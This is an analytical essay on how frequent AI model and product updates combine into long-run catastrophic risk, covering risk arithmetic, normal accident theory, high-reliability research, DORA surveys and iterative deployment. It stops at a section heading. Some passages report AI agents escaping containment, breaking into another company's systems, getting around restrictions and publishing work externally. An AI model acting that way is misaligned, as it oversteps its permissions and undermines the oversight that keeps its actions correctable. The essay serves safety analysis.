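# Frequent model updates and rare catastrophic failures: whether they are unavoidable and how to bound them

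## Model updates, rare failures and how small risks add up

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model and the software, instructions and safeguards around it. Its developer keeps changing all of these while people use the system. Companies that run large language models now replace the model every few weeks and change the surrounding parts even more often. Most changes improve the system or do little harm, but one could introduce a rare, severe fault that tests miss and that does great damage before anyone finds it.

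There are roughly three views of this danger. Some people hold that such failures are unavoidable in systems this complex. Others think that testing and gradual release can keep their probability below a stated limit. A third group trusts only the design rules and change control used in aviation and nuclear power, where anyone who wants to alter a critical part must first show that the altered system is safe. These groups disagree about facts, but they also mean different things by "unavoidable", and we need some simple arithmetic to distinguish those meanings.

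### What changes, and how often

An update is any change to a system in service, and a release puts the updated version into use. The most visible kind of update is a new set of model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, launched new models on twelve days between 5 February and 9 November 2026. Its *Release notes* (2026) list the first eleven, up to 7 October, and its *Announcements* add the last. The gaps between launches ranged from six to 58 days and averaged 25. The launches cover several sizes of model, so a customer who used only the large Opus models got only five new versions. Still, Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5* (2026) notes that Anthropic renewed its entire range between 22 September and 9 November.

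The longest gap between new models ran from 17 February to 16 April, but Anthropic kept changing its products during that time. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort, roughly how long the model thinks before it answers, in its programming assistant Claude Code. On 23 March, according to Anthropic, some subscribers gained the option of letting Claude operate their computers. On 26 March the company changed the serving software, which passes each conversation to the model. The change was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session that had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April, along with a new model, the company added a line to the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the user's words) to shorten replies.

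Three of these four changes made the product worse, and none of the three changed the model's weights. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to them. Users disliked the lower effort. The change that cleared old reasoning had a bug that made it run on every turn, so Claude became forgetful. The new line in the prompt had passed several weeks of internal testing, but when Anthropic later ran a broader set of evaluations, the line lowered performance on one of them by 3%.

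Tools and permissions can change as well. In July 2026, Claude's connection to Microsoft 365, which could previously only search and read, gained the ability to send email and to create and edit files if an administrator allowed it. The same model making the same mistake could now do more damage. Developers can also change safeguards separately from the model. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026) describes the two products as one model with different levels of safeguards. The successor, Fable 5.2, makes about 55% fewer unneeded safety blocks, according to the company's own figure in Mint's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 launched*. For severe failures, the more important figure is how many needed blocks were also lost.

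Customers can keep using an old model only until it is retired. Under the policy in *Model deprecations*, Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model, and requests to a retired model fail. Anthropic announced on 5 June 2026 that it would retire Claude Opus 4.1, and did so on 5 August.

### Catastrophic failures and bounds

A catastrophic failure causes very large harm that withdrawing the update, even promptly, cannot undo. The Claude Code faults were far from catastrophic. Users lost time and some of their usage allowance, and the company had fixed all three changes by 20 April. Developers can also withdraw a whole model quickly. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after its launch, and restored it on 1 July.

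A bound is an upper limit on the probability of such a failure, given with a numerical level of confidence. An assessment of "less than one in a million" has no definite meaning until the assessor adds how sure the evidence makes them.

It also needs a unit. A demand is one occasion on which the system must act correctly, such as a request, a trip or a flight. Tests measure risk per demand, since a test consists of demands. Someone deciding whether to ship needs to know the risk per release, which is the chance that a version leads to catastrophe before the next one replaces it. Risk per release can be far larger than risk per demand. If the risk is one in ten million per demand, a service that handles a hundred million demands a week should expect ten failures a week.

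### How the risks of many releases add up

Let *p* be the risk per release. If all releases carry the same *p* and are independent of one another, the chance of getting through one without catastrophe is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* of them is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Weekly releases over ten years give *n* = 520. Twelve releases a year, close to the pace of Anthropic's model launches in 2026, give *n* = 120 over the same period.

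| Risk per release | Ten years, 12 a year | Ten years, weekly |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 70% | 99.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 11% | 41% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.2% | 5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.12% | 0.5% |

When the total risk is small, it is close to *n* times *p*. To keep the total risk from ten years of weekly releases below 1%, a developer would have to keep the risk of each release below about 1 in 52,000. The table supports releasing less often only if *p* stays the same when the interval changes. An update that combines a month of changes may well carry more risk than a weekly one, so choosing the interval requires a model of how it affects both the number of releases and the risk of each.

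For any fixed *p* above zero, however small, the total approaches 100% as *n* grows. The engineer Martin Hellman based his case against nuclear deterrence on this in his Cold War essay *Nuclear War*. Someone who plays Russian roulette once a day with a 600-chambered revolver has only a 5% risk of being shot in the first month. They can expect to live a hundred times as long as they would with a six-chambered gun, but they will still eventually be shot. Hellman saw every small war and false alarm as another pull of the trigger, so he thought reducing the number of weapons would postpone the disaster but not prevent it.

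### When the total stays short of certainty

Hellman's conclusion holds only if the risk stays constant or falls too slowly. Let release *i* have its own risk *p*ᵢ of failing. The chance that no release ever fails is the product (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)(1 − *p*₃)…, and if no *p*ᵢ equals 1, this product is zero exactly when the *p*ᵢ sum to infinity.

The proof uses the fact that 1 − *x* is never greater than e^(−*x*). The product is therefore at most e raised to minus the sum, which shrinks to zero if the sum grows without limit. If the sum is finite, the risks after some release add up to less than 1. The chance of at least one failure among several events never exceeds the sum of their separate chances, so the chance that all these later releases pass safely is above zero. The same is true of the earlier releases, because there are only finitely many of them.

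If the first release carries a risk of 0.001 and each later one carries 1% less than the one before, the risks add up to 0.001 / (1 − 0.99) = 0.1. The total risk therefore never exceeds 10%, however many releases follow, and its exact limit is about 9.5%. The Strategist's *Is nuclear war inevitable?* (2022) quotes Richard Garwin, who designed the first hydrogen bomb, making the same calculation for nuclear war. If the risk is 1% this year and falls by 20% each year, the total for all time is 5%.

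This condition is hard to meet. In the example, the 520th release must carry a risk of only about 1 in 184,000, even though the system may have gained new abilities and permissions by then. Convergence is also a poor guide to the risk over any period people care about. If the risk of release *i* is 0.001/*i*, the sum is infinite and catastrophe is certain in the long run, but the total risk after 520 releases is 0.7%, and reaching 50% would take more than 10^300 releases. The series that converges to 9.5% has almost all of its risk in the first ten years, so over that period it is much more dangerous than the series that makes catastrophe certain eventually.

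The formula's other weak point is its assumption that failures are independent. The Strategist objects to comparisons with coin tosses because human affairs resemble loaded dice, where one throw alters the odds of the next: nuclear war was less likely in 1963 because it had come so close in 1962. Software failures can also change later odds. After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic promised broader evaluations, gradual rollouts and a waiting period for any change that might come at the expense of intelligence. The formula still holds if *p*ᵢ is the chance of failure at release *i* given that no failure has happened before.

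When *p* is uncertain, putting its average into the formula overstates the long-run risk. Suppose an assessor thinks it equally likely that none of a developer's releases carries any catastrophic risk or that every release carries a risk of 1 in 500. The average is 1 in 1,000, for which the formula gives a ten-year total of 41%. Averaging the totals for the two cases instead gives 32%, and that figure can never pass 50% over any period. The assessor also can't tell from the average which of the two cases is true.

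### What makes up the risk of one release

The risk per release is itself a product of three probabilities:

- the chance that the version carries a dangerous fault;
- the chance, if it does, that the fault acts before anyone finds and removes it;
- the chance, if it acts, that nothing contains the harm.

If the three factors are 1 in 20, 1 in 10 and 1 in 5, their product is 1 in 1,000. Halving any factor halves the product, so people with very different remedies can all claim to reduce the same risk. Design rules and testing act on the first factor. Canary releases, which apply an update to a small share of live traffic first, act mainly on the second. Separate monitors and tight permissions act mainly on the third.

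The "if" in the second and third lines matters because whatever hid a fault from the testers may also hide it in service. The caching bug is a mild example. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for an hour, and it got past human and automated code review, several kinds of test and the staff's own use of the product. Anthropic then needed over a week after release to find and confirm the cause, partly because the circumstances were so unusual and partly because two unrelated experiments masked the bug. Multiplying factors estimated from ordinary faults will therefore give too low a figure.

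The middle factor depends on the risk per demand. If a fault shows itself with probability *q* on each demand, the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* demands is 1 − (1 − *q*)^*n*. If *q* is one in a million, a test of 100,000 demands will reveal the fault about one time in ten, while ten million demands in live service will almost certainly trigger it. Lorenzo Strigini, in *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, a talk on autonomous vehicles, adds that faults of design or learning cause failures with high probability in specific situations, rather than at random as a worn part does. So *q* mostly reflects how often those situations arise, and it can change when the users change, even without a model update.

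### What a clean record supports

The same formula can be used to bound the failure rate after a run without failures. If the true rate is *q*, the probability of no failures in *n* demands is (1 − *q*)^*n*. Setting this equal to 0.05 and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *q*) ≈ −3. Since ln(1 − *q*) is close to −*q* when *q* is small, *q* ≈ 3/*n*. This 95% upper bound is known as the rule of three. At any higher rate, a run of *n* demands without failures would occur less than 5% of the time. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/*n*.

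A thousand demands without a failure thus support a bound of 3 failures in 1,000 demands, and a bound of one in a million requires three million failure-free demands. For cars, Strigini cites a calculation by Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation. Showing with 95% confidence that a vehicle causes no more than about one death per 100 million miles would require 275 million miles of driving without a death, which would take a fleet of 100 vehicles twelve and a half years of continuous driving.

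Using the rule means assuming that the demands resemble real use, that someone would notice a failure, and that the system stays the same throughout the count. Frequent updates break the last assumption. Strigini notes that he assumes an unchanging system in his own models, "but actually manufacturers keep updating their systems". Strictly, the count restarts from zero with each new version unless there is an argument for carrying over the old evidence.

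Counting releases instead of demands does not help. Twelve releases in a row without catastrophe would support a 95% bound of only 22% per release (calculated exactly, because the 3/*n* approximation is too rough for so few releases). Supporting a bound of 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 releases without catastrophe, or 58 years of weekly releases. Developers therefore have to estimate their risk per release from evidence about the separate factors, because they cannot learn it from their track record alone.

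### Three senses of "unavoidable"

People who call catastrophic failure unavoidable may mean that it is certain in the long run. Hellman means this, and so, roughly, do proponents of normal accident theory, which holds that complex, tightly coupled systems by their nature eventually produce severe accidents. The claim is true if the risks sum to infinity over time. Someone who accepts it may still think the next ten years are quite safe.

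Others mean that the evidence cannot rule out the failure with enough confidence. Strigini concludes that a strong guarantee, on the order of one in 100 million or better, cannot be had for the whole lifetime of a vehicle fleet, and he argues for making claims about shorter periods of operation. A developer may be unable to prove that a version is free of dangerous faults even when it is. Better tests and longer records help with this problem but not with the first, because measuring a risk more exactly does not reduce it.

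A failure is avoidable in the last sense, but only by giving up more than any developer will accept. A developer that stopped releasing models would keep the current version's faults while its competitors moved ahead. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave some indication of how long a delay a developer will accept when he announced a safety delay of at least six weeks on 30 November 2026. Press accounts differ on what he delayed. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that it was the start of the next model's training, which moves from November to January, while Omni's *Anthropic senarelägger släpp* reports that it was the public release. Amodei called six weeks significant in a race where the leading American companies are seldom more than a few months apart. That judgement is about competition and would change if a regulator or an agreement among the companies imposed the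 same wait on all of them.

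## The case that severe failures are unavoidable

The American sociologist Charles Perrow made the best-known argument that some technologies are bound to produce severe accidents. He developed it after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and published it in his 1984 book *Normal Accidents*. While Hellman took the risk of nuclear war as given and showed that repetition makes disaster certain, Perrow tried to explain why no amount of care can eliminate the risk in certain systems.

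### Interactive complexity and tight coupling

Any part of a system can fail, including its design, equipment, procedures and operators. Designers therefore add backups and alarms, which handle most single failures. But Perrow explains in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his theory, that two or more small failures occasionally interact in a way nobody anticipated. The combination gets past the safeguards and baffles the operators.

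Interactive complexity is the potential for such unplanned interactions. It is high when parts share connections or feed back into one another, and when operators must infer what is happening from indirect readings. An assembly line has little, because a fault in the middle will not combine unexpectedly with a fault near the end. A chemical plant has more, because it may use waste heat from one stage to warm another.

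A tightly coupled system has little slack. Its steps cannot be delayed, their order is fixed, and missing parts have few substitutes, so a failure spreads before anyone can isolate it. A dam is tightly coupled but simple. A university is complex, but it is loosely coupled because it can find another teacher or reverse a bad decision. A nuclear plant is both complex and tightly coupled, and Perrow argued that such systems will eventually have accidents that nobody could have foreseen or stopped. He called these accidents "normal" because they are inherent in the system, even if very rare.

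### Three Mile Island, step by step

In the Three Mile Island reactor, high-pressure water carried heat from the core to steam generators, where it boiled a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which normally held both water and steam, kept the pressure steady. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island reconstructed how this arrangement failed on 28 March 1979.

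1. Just after 4 a.m., the pumps feeding the steam generators stopped. The probable trigger was a faulty valve that let water into an air line, which had happened at least twice before.
2. Emergency pumps started within seconds, but two closed valves kept their water from reaching the steam generators. The operators did not notice for eight minutes. A maintenance tag covered one of the two warning lights.
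3. Pressure rose around the core, so a relief valve opened and the reactor shut itself down, both as designed. The relief valve should then have closed, but it stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators believed that it had closed.
4. Cooling water poured out through the valve, and injection pumps came on automatically to replace it. The water level in the pressurizer was rising, however, and no instrument showed the level in the core. The operators' training had taught them not to let the pressurizer fill up, so they cut the injection from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100.
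5. Water in the core began to boil. The steam pushed more water into the pressurizer, so its level kept rising while the core was running short. More than 100 alarms went off, and the printer that logged them fell an hour and a half behind.
6. At 6:22 a.m. the operators closed a backup valve, which stopped the leak, but almost another hour passed before they restored the injection. By then the core had suffered severe damage.

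Over half of the reactor core at Three Mile Island melted, according to Perrow's entry. Little radioactivity escaped, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on the Three Mile Island Accident* reports no detectable health effects.

The Commission found that the core would have survived, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the injection running. Perrow argues in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) that their decision not to was an error only in hindsight, because they had to choose before they could know what kind of accident they were in. Some experts at Babcock & Wilcox, which built the reactor, shared their fear of filling the pressurizer. Perrow's later entry counts four failures, each of which the plant would have handled easily if it had happened alone.

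### How a safety device can add risk

The misleading light was itself a safety improvement, which the plant had added after an earlier failure of the same valve, when operators had no easy way to tell whether the valve was open. Another safeguard, a backup cooling system, leaked so badly that a supervisor did not trust it and chose to vent radioactive gas instead. After the accident, Babcock & Wilcox told plants with the same equipment to keep the injection running. Perrow reports that within months those instructions proved dangerous at another plant, and the next version was closer to the pre-accident instructions.

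A safety device can also cause an accident directly. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) gives the example of the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan. In 1966, a piece of zirconium fitted there as an extra safety feature broke off and blocked the coolant, and part of the core melted.

Safety devices may still do more good than harm on average, and Perrow accepted that they help, but he claimed that they stop helping at some point. As a made-up example, suppose a system has an accident risk of 10 in 10,000. A safeguard catches 90% of those accidents but introduces a new risk of 1 in 10,000, so the total falls to 2 in 10,000. A second safeguard with the same properties lowers the total only to 1.2, and adding more can't bring it below about 1.1. If the second safeguard instead introduces twice as much new risk, because it can also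 interact with the first, the total rises to 2.2. Determining whether a real system has reached that point requires measurement, and Perrow's examples aren't enough.

### Drift towards the edge of safety

Perrow's purest case is an accident in which nobody did anything seriously wrong. The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen argued in 1997 that organisations make such accidents more likely over time, because pressure to save money and effort pushes everyday work towards the limit of safe operation. People cannot see exactly where that limit is, and each small step towards it that causes no harm makes the next one look reasonable.

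The sociologist Diane Vaughan found a similar process behind the loss of the Space Shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Each flight that survived made the erosion seem more acceptable, until people who wanted to delay a launch had to prove that launching was unsafe. Vaughan called this process, in which a departure from a safety standard becomes normal because nothing terrible has happened yet, the normalization of deviance.

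Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply her account to AI companies. They argue that competition puts the burden of proof on employees who urge caution, and that warnings from safety teams may not reach or sway the people who decide on a release. The companies also define and run most of their own safety evaluations. Each model that causes no catastrophe then becomes part of the case for releasing the next, more capable one. If so, the risk per release could rise as the record of safe releases grows, whereas it would have to fall to keep the cumulative probability of a catastrophe below certainty.

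A short run of safe releases is weak evidence that the next one will be safe, especially when the next model is more capable. Barkett and colleagues therefore want each new generation of models to have its own safety evidence, independent of how earlier generations performed.

Their historical cases are all disasters, and they acknowledge that these show how drift works but not how often it ends in failure. Perrow made a similar complaint about accident investigators, who find conditions A and B after an accident and blame them without checking the plants that had A and B and no accident. Without that comparison, nobody can say how much drift adds to the risk.

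### AI systems and their updates

Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argued in 2018 that regulators should prepare for "normal AI accidents". Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) develop the idea in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?*, arguing that modern AI easily meets the condition of complexity because nobody can directly interpret how a large neural network will treat an input it has not seen. Older translation software worked in separate steps, and engineers could check the text for errors between them, but a single network that does the whole job has no such checkpoints.

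They found the second condition largely missing. They described AI models as "not tightly coupled" because few systems connected one model to another, but they expected this to change. They gave a language model linked to the brakes and steering of a self-driving car as an example of a dangerous combination, and suggested loosening the link by asking the user to confirm each operation.

Their description of AI in 2023, that systems could not take on tasks nobody had designed them for, dated quickly. Barkett and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that by July 2026, agents under evaluation had chained together several security flaws to escape containment and had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. Even so, coupling depends on how people use a model. A chatbot is loosely coupled if its user reads every answer before acting on it, but the same model is more tightly coupled when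 it has permission to send email or run commands.

Neither Perrow nor Bianchi and colleagues wrote about frequent updates, but the theory implies that each update can introduce untested interactions. Suppose a service has 20 parts that can affect one another, such as a model, its instructions, its tools and its filters. There are 190 possible pairs of parts and 1,140 possible groups of three. Replacing one part changes 19 of the pairs and 171 of the groups of three, and testing the new part alone covers none of these. Most of these combinations will be harmless, but the developer has no experience with any of them and may have little time to gain it before the next update. The sociologist John Downer makes a related argument that airliners are reliable largely because their designs change so little.

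The caching bug in Claude Code is a small example of this pattern, since it depended on an unusual combination of circumstances. The service was loosely coupled enough for engineers to find and fix the bug before it did lasting damage.

An update can also remove a dangerous interaction, so the theory does not show that a system becomes riskier with every change. That would require developers to create dangerous interactions faster than they find and remove them, and neither Perrow nor his successors in AI measure either rate.

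### Organisations with good records

A group of researchers, mostly at Berkeley, answered Perrow by studying organisations that do dangerous work with few accidents, which they called high reliability organisations. Their main examples were American aircraft carriers and air traffic control. They reported that leaders in these organisations give safety the same priority as performance, staff study near misses as well as accidents, and people and equipment back one another up.

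The high reliability researchers also had an answer to Perrow's doubt that an organisation could combine central and local control. Tight coupling requires central control because someone who can see the whole system must respond at once, but complexity requires local control because only the people closest to a strange fault can make sense of it. The researchers reported that, in the organisations they studied, authority was central in routine work and passed to whoever had the relevant expertise when trouble began.

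Dulac and colleagues object that these organisations are not a valid test of Perrow's theory, because they are not tightly coupled. Air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors and keep aircraft far enough apart to leave time to correct mistakes. A carrier in peacetime can delay or divert its aircraft. The high reliability researchers themselves wrote that the people they studied knew "almost everything technical about what they are doing".

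This objection is especially damaging when updates are frequent. Dulac and colleagues count only a few major changes in nearly 75 years of aircraft carrier operations, the greatest of which was the arrival of jet aircraft. A crew can use what it learns from a near miss when its equipment will be much the same next year. An AI company's staff can copy the crew's habits, but some of what they learn about one model will not apply to its replacement a month later.

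Dulac and colleagues also think Perrow is too pessimistic because, they argue, he considered only one engineering remedy, redundancy. Engineers can also remove a hazard, simplify a design or separate its parts. They can limit harm without predicting its cause, as ships do by carrying lifeboats. The criticism is a little unfair, since Perrow himself recommended redesigning dangerous systems to be simpler and more loosely coupled. He and his critics disagree mainly about how often anyone will pay for such redesigns.

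### Sagan's comparison

The political scientist Scott Sagan compared the two theories in his 1993 book *The Limits of Safety*, using accidents and near misses in the American nuclear weapons system. This was a hard test of Perrow's theory because high reliability methods should have worked there if they worked anywhere, since the military had strong reasons to prevent accidents and could impose strict discipline.

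Sagan concluded that normal accident theory explained the record better. Perrow reports that Sagan found training was often ineffective, and that the organisations frequently failed to learn from accidents and sometimes drew lessons that made matters worse. Sagan attributed this partly to the limits of what people can understand under great uncertainty, and partly to military groups whose interests competed with safety. He later argued that redundant safety devices can do more harm than good.

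One example of a severe failure is a false alarm in 1979, when computers reported a major Soviet nuclear attack and the United States took the first steps towards retaliation. *Machine Failing*, a 2024 article in the *Texas National Security Review*, attributes the alarm to someone inserting training data into the system at the same time as a circuit briefly failed in a ground station, a coincidence that would have been hard to predict.

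Still, none of the near misses led to a nuclear war. Sagan showed that the safeguards failed more often than officials had assumed, and for reasons that Perrow's theory predicts, but an optimist can reply that enough of them held every time. We cannot use a record of many near misses and no catastrophe to determine how likely the next near miss is to become a catastrophe.

### Flaws that begin in development

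*Machine Failing* criticizes both theories for starting their explanations after the military has put a system into use. It traces accidents back to how the military buys software. Contractors usually work through a fixed sequence of requirements, design, development, testing and deployment, known as the waterfall model. The people who will operate the system try it only near the end, when changing the design is slow and expensive. This leads to confusing controls, undiscovered hazards, and known faults that nobody fixes.

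The article tests this explanation on three accidents and one success. In the accidents, the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Patriot missile batteries attacked friendly aircraft in 2003, and the USS *John McCain* collided with a tanker in 2017, killing ten sailors. The success is the 2021 airlift from Kabul, where developers improved the planning software in repeated small steps and reduced the risks.

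An earlier Patriot failure, in the last days of the Gulf War, shows that delaying an update can also be fatal. A battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 American soldiers. Its software lost precision when it ran for a long time without a restart. Specialists knew about the fault and had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect anyone to run the system for so long.

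These cases show that some software accidents blamed on complexity have ordinary causes that a better process would remove. They are weaker evidence that frequent updates make a system safe overall, because only one of the four involves frequent updates. User feedback also works best on faults that users encounter, and it may not reveal a rare fault until the harm is done.

### How well the theory holds up

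Perrow's theory identifies the systems that are prone to severe accidents but gives no way to calculate how often those accidents will happen. In his 1981 article, he counted at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents at American nuclear plants before Three Mile Island and expected about sixteen more within five years. He reached that forecast by extending the past record rather than deriving it from complexity or coupling.

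Perrow also thought that the rarity of such accidents would give the industry "another five or ten years of grace". More than four decades later, the NRC still describes Three Mile Island as the most serious accident at an American commercial nuclear plant. It credits the reforms that followed with improving safety, including better training and instruments, which Perrow had called useful but minor. As the regulator, the NRC has an interest in that conclusion. But Perrow's theory doesn't give an accident rate, so we can't use it to determine whether the reforms worked or the country was lucky.

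Conventional risk analysis did better than Perrow's account would suggest. A 1974 government study had estimated the chances of small coolant leaks, and the Commission noted that, on those figures, an accident like Three Mile Island was to be expected within the 400 reactor-years that American plants had accumulated. The study's analysts made their estimates without foreseeing the exact sequence of events.

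In September 1977 the same type of valve had already stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators there had also cut the injection. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox recognised the danger, but the company did not warn other plants. Perrow replied that such warnings stand out only afterwards, from among thousands of reports that lead to nothing. The Australian sociologist Andrew Hopkins disagrees, arguing in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?* (2001) that management failures, particularly in passing on information, readily explain the accident, and that it was not a normal accident in Perrow's own sense.

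If Hopkins is right, the theory loses its main example. He also criticizes the theory more broadly in *The limits of normal accident theory*, calling its concepts "ill-defined" and saying it covers only a very small category of accidents. Vague definitions make a theory hard to refute. If a complex system runs safely for decades, a defender can say it must have been loosely coupled, or that its accident has yet to come.

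The definitions are loose enough to allow disagreement about Chernobyl. Bianchi and colleagues say that the disaster unfolded much as Perrow had described, while Perrow wrote that it was not truly a system accident. He said the same of *Challenger* and of the 1984 gas leak at Bhopal in India, which killed thousands. In each case he blamed large, avoidable mistakes. He did cite one study that measured complexity and coupling in chemical plants and supported his theory, so the concepts can be tested. But if most great disasters have been avoidable, the worst AI update may well involve an ordinary mistake that someone could have caught.

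### Which sense of "unavoidable" the theory supports

The theory supports the first of the three senses, that failure is certain in the long run, but only if systems remain complex and tightly coupled and the risks of successive releases add up without limit. Perrow's later writing gives a reason why the risks might not add up this way. He observed that almost all the systems that started out complex and tightly coupled became simpler or more loosely coupled, and so avoided disasters.

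He also distinguished accidents from catastrophes. After Bhopal, the American government counted 17 chemical releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly. None was, because the wind, the time of day or the distance to the nearest homes happened to be favourable. If the releases were comparable and independent, the 95% upper bound on the chance that such a release becomes a catastrophe is about 16%. Inevitable accidents therefore need not be catastrophic, although a chance as high as 16% would still be worrying.

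The theory gives less support to the claim that evidence can never rule out a failure with enough confidence. Perrow explains why analysts will miss some interactions, but he does not establish a limit on what testing or operating experience can show. His policy advice fits the remaining sense of "unavoidable", in which people could avoid the failure but only by giving up more than they are willing to. He wanted society to abandon the most dangerous systems, shrink them, or redesign them even if that made them less efficient. For an AI service, the redesign might mean fewer permissions and human approval before any irreversible action, which would make the service slower and less useful.

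## The case for small, frequent and staged releases

People who favour frequent releases can accept Perrow's point that nobody foresees every interaction in a complex system. They conclude that developers should keep each change small, release it to few users at first and make it easy to undo. In Perrow's terms, this loosens the coupling, because a fault in a version that serves 1% of users can do less damage before someone finds it.

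### Small changes and quick repair

The practice comes from software engineering, where it is called continuous delivery. Developers merge their work in small pieces, automated tests run on every piece, and the software is always ready to release. Gene Kim, who worked on an early survey of these methods in 2013, writes in his foreword to DORA's *State of AI-assisted Software Development* (2025) that releases once often involved hundreds of risky manual steps. They caused so much disruption that teams dared to make them only once a year. By 2015 Amazon was making 136,000 releases a day, after splitting one large program into thousands of services.

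Failures are easier to diagnose when releases are small. If a company releases 30 changes together and something breaks, the cause may be any one of the 30 or any of the 435 pairs, since some changes can be harmful only in combination. If the company had released them one at a time, with long enough gaps to notice a fault, it would suspect the latest change first. Removing that change would fix the problem even if it was harmful only in combination with an earlier one.

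Small changes are also easier to reverse. If a company ships a bad change together with 29 useful ones, reversing the release removes the useful changes too, so the company has a reason to leave them all in place while its engineers look for the fault.

The time between releases matters as much as their size, because frequent changes that overlap can make diagnosis harder than one large release would. Anthropic was slow to find the caching bug in Claude Code partly because two unrelated experiments were running at the same time.

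The argument also fits an AI system's tools and instructions better than its model weights. Engineers can withdraw a single tool or line of instructions. New weights are rarely a small change in this sense, because training adjusts a vast number of values together, and nobody can list the resulting differences in behaviour or undo one of them on its own.

### What the DORA surveys found

The best-known evidence for frequent releases comes from DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research group at Google Cloud. Its 2025 survey ran from 13 June to 21 July and drew nearly 5,000 responses from technology workers. DORA asked them how often their organisation released software, what percentage of changes degraded the service and needed a fix or rollback (the change failure rate), and how long it usually took to restore the service afterwards.

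About 45% of respondents reported at least one release a week, and 16% reported several a day. Only 8.5% put their change failure rate at 2% or less, while 38% put it above 16%. After a failed change, 57% could usually restore the service within a day and 21% within an hour, but about 15% needed more than a week.

DORA calls the trade-off between speed and stability a "myth". It sorted respondents statistically into seven groups. Two of these, with 40% of the sample, combined speed with stability, so a team can have both. Another 15% of respondents were slow and stable, and 11% released regularly on systems that kept breaking. These results don't show that releasing more often makes a team more stable, since good tests and enough staff may let a team both release often and fail rarely. To test for a causal effect, researchers would have to change how often some teams release and leave similar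 teams alone.

The change failure rate can also mislead because it counts failures per change. A team that releases daily and fails 5% of the time has about 18 failures a year, while one that releases monthly and fails 20% of the time has two or three. If the first team recovers in an hour and the second in three days, the first loses far less service, which is why continuous delivery emphasizes fast recovery. If the harm is irreversible, however, recovery time is irrelevant and the first team's record is worse.

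The survey is also limited because respondents estimated these figures themselves, in broad bands, and none of the questions about releases covered the severity of failures. *DORA 2025* (2025), from RedMonk, an analyst firm whose clients include Google, adds that the groups come from each year's data and so cannot serve as fixed standards. In 2024, DORA also moved recovery time from its measures of stability to its measures of speed. Results from different years therefore do not test quite the same claim.

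Respondents who used AI more reported faster delivery but also more instability, which complicates the case for speed. The effects are relative, and Nathen Harvey, who leads DORA, told TechTarget that the improvements were not huge. *Balancing AI tensions*, by Baolin and Harvey, reports that developers often spend the time they save writing code on checking it. DORA's 2026 report on the returns from AI warns that testing and approval become bottlenecks when developers produce code much faster (summarised in Japanese in @IT's *「生成AIは失敗だった？」 コーディング／開発現場で生産性が下がる3つの理由*, 2026).

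Spotify faced this problem when AI tools more than doubled the number of changes its developers merged each month. According to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026), the company reviewed its quality controls and changed its testing, monitoring and rollback capacity. A company that makes changes faster without expanding its capacity to check them shouldn't expect to match the stability of DORA's best teams.

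### OpenAI's argument for iterative deployment

OpenAI makes the broader claim that releasing each model helps to make the next one safe. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at all cognitive tasks, to arrive in a sudden leap. It therefore thought it safest to treat even weak systems with great caution, and at first withheld GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The company now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If each one resembles the next, the problems people have with today's model show developers what to fix before a more powerful one arrives, and society has time to adapt. OpenAI calls this step-by-step release of models iterative deployment.

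The argument depends on later models resembling earlier ones, and OpenAI describes lessons from earlier models as "useful but not definitive" for later ones. OpenAI also accepts that some models may be too risky to release widely. It might restrict such a model to trusted users or a controlled setting, or release tools the model developed without releasing the model.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal trial of a model that could work alone for long periods. The model got around restrictions in ways that the existing tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the incidents into new tests, trained the model further and added a monitor that follows a whole sequence of actions. When engineers replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the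 ones they missed to be low in severity. OpenAI then restored limited access.

This supports OpenAI's conclusion that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, although OpenAI was evaluating its own fix. It also supports limited release in particular, since only a restricted group inside the company was using the model. Even so, in one incident the model posted some of its work on a public website, and other people had used it before OpenAI took it down. The work was a harmless improvement to a training method, but OpenAI could not have recalled it if it had been dangerous.

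Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the company's earlier statement of principles tips it towards releasing models unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Iterative deployment doesn't require that burden of proof, because a company could demand strong evidence of safety before each small step and still learn from it. But a small first step makes it easier to argue that the evidence can wait. If the step goes well, the company may treat its success as evidence for a larger one, as in Vaughan's account of *Challenger*.

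### A staged rollout, step by step

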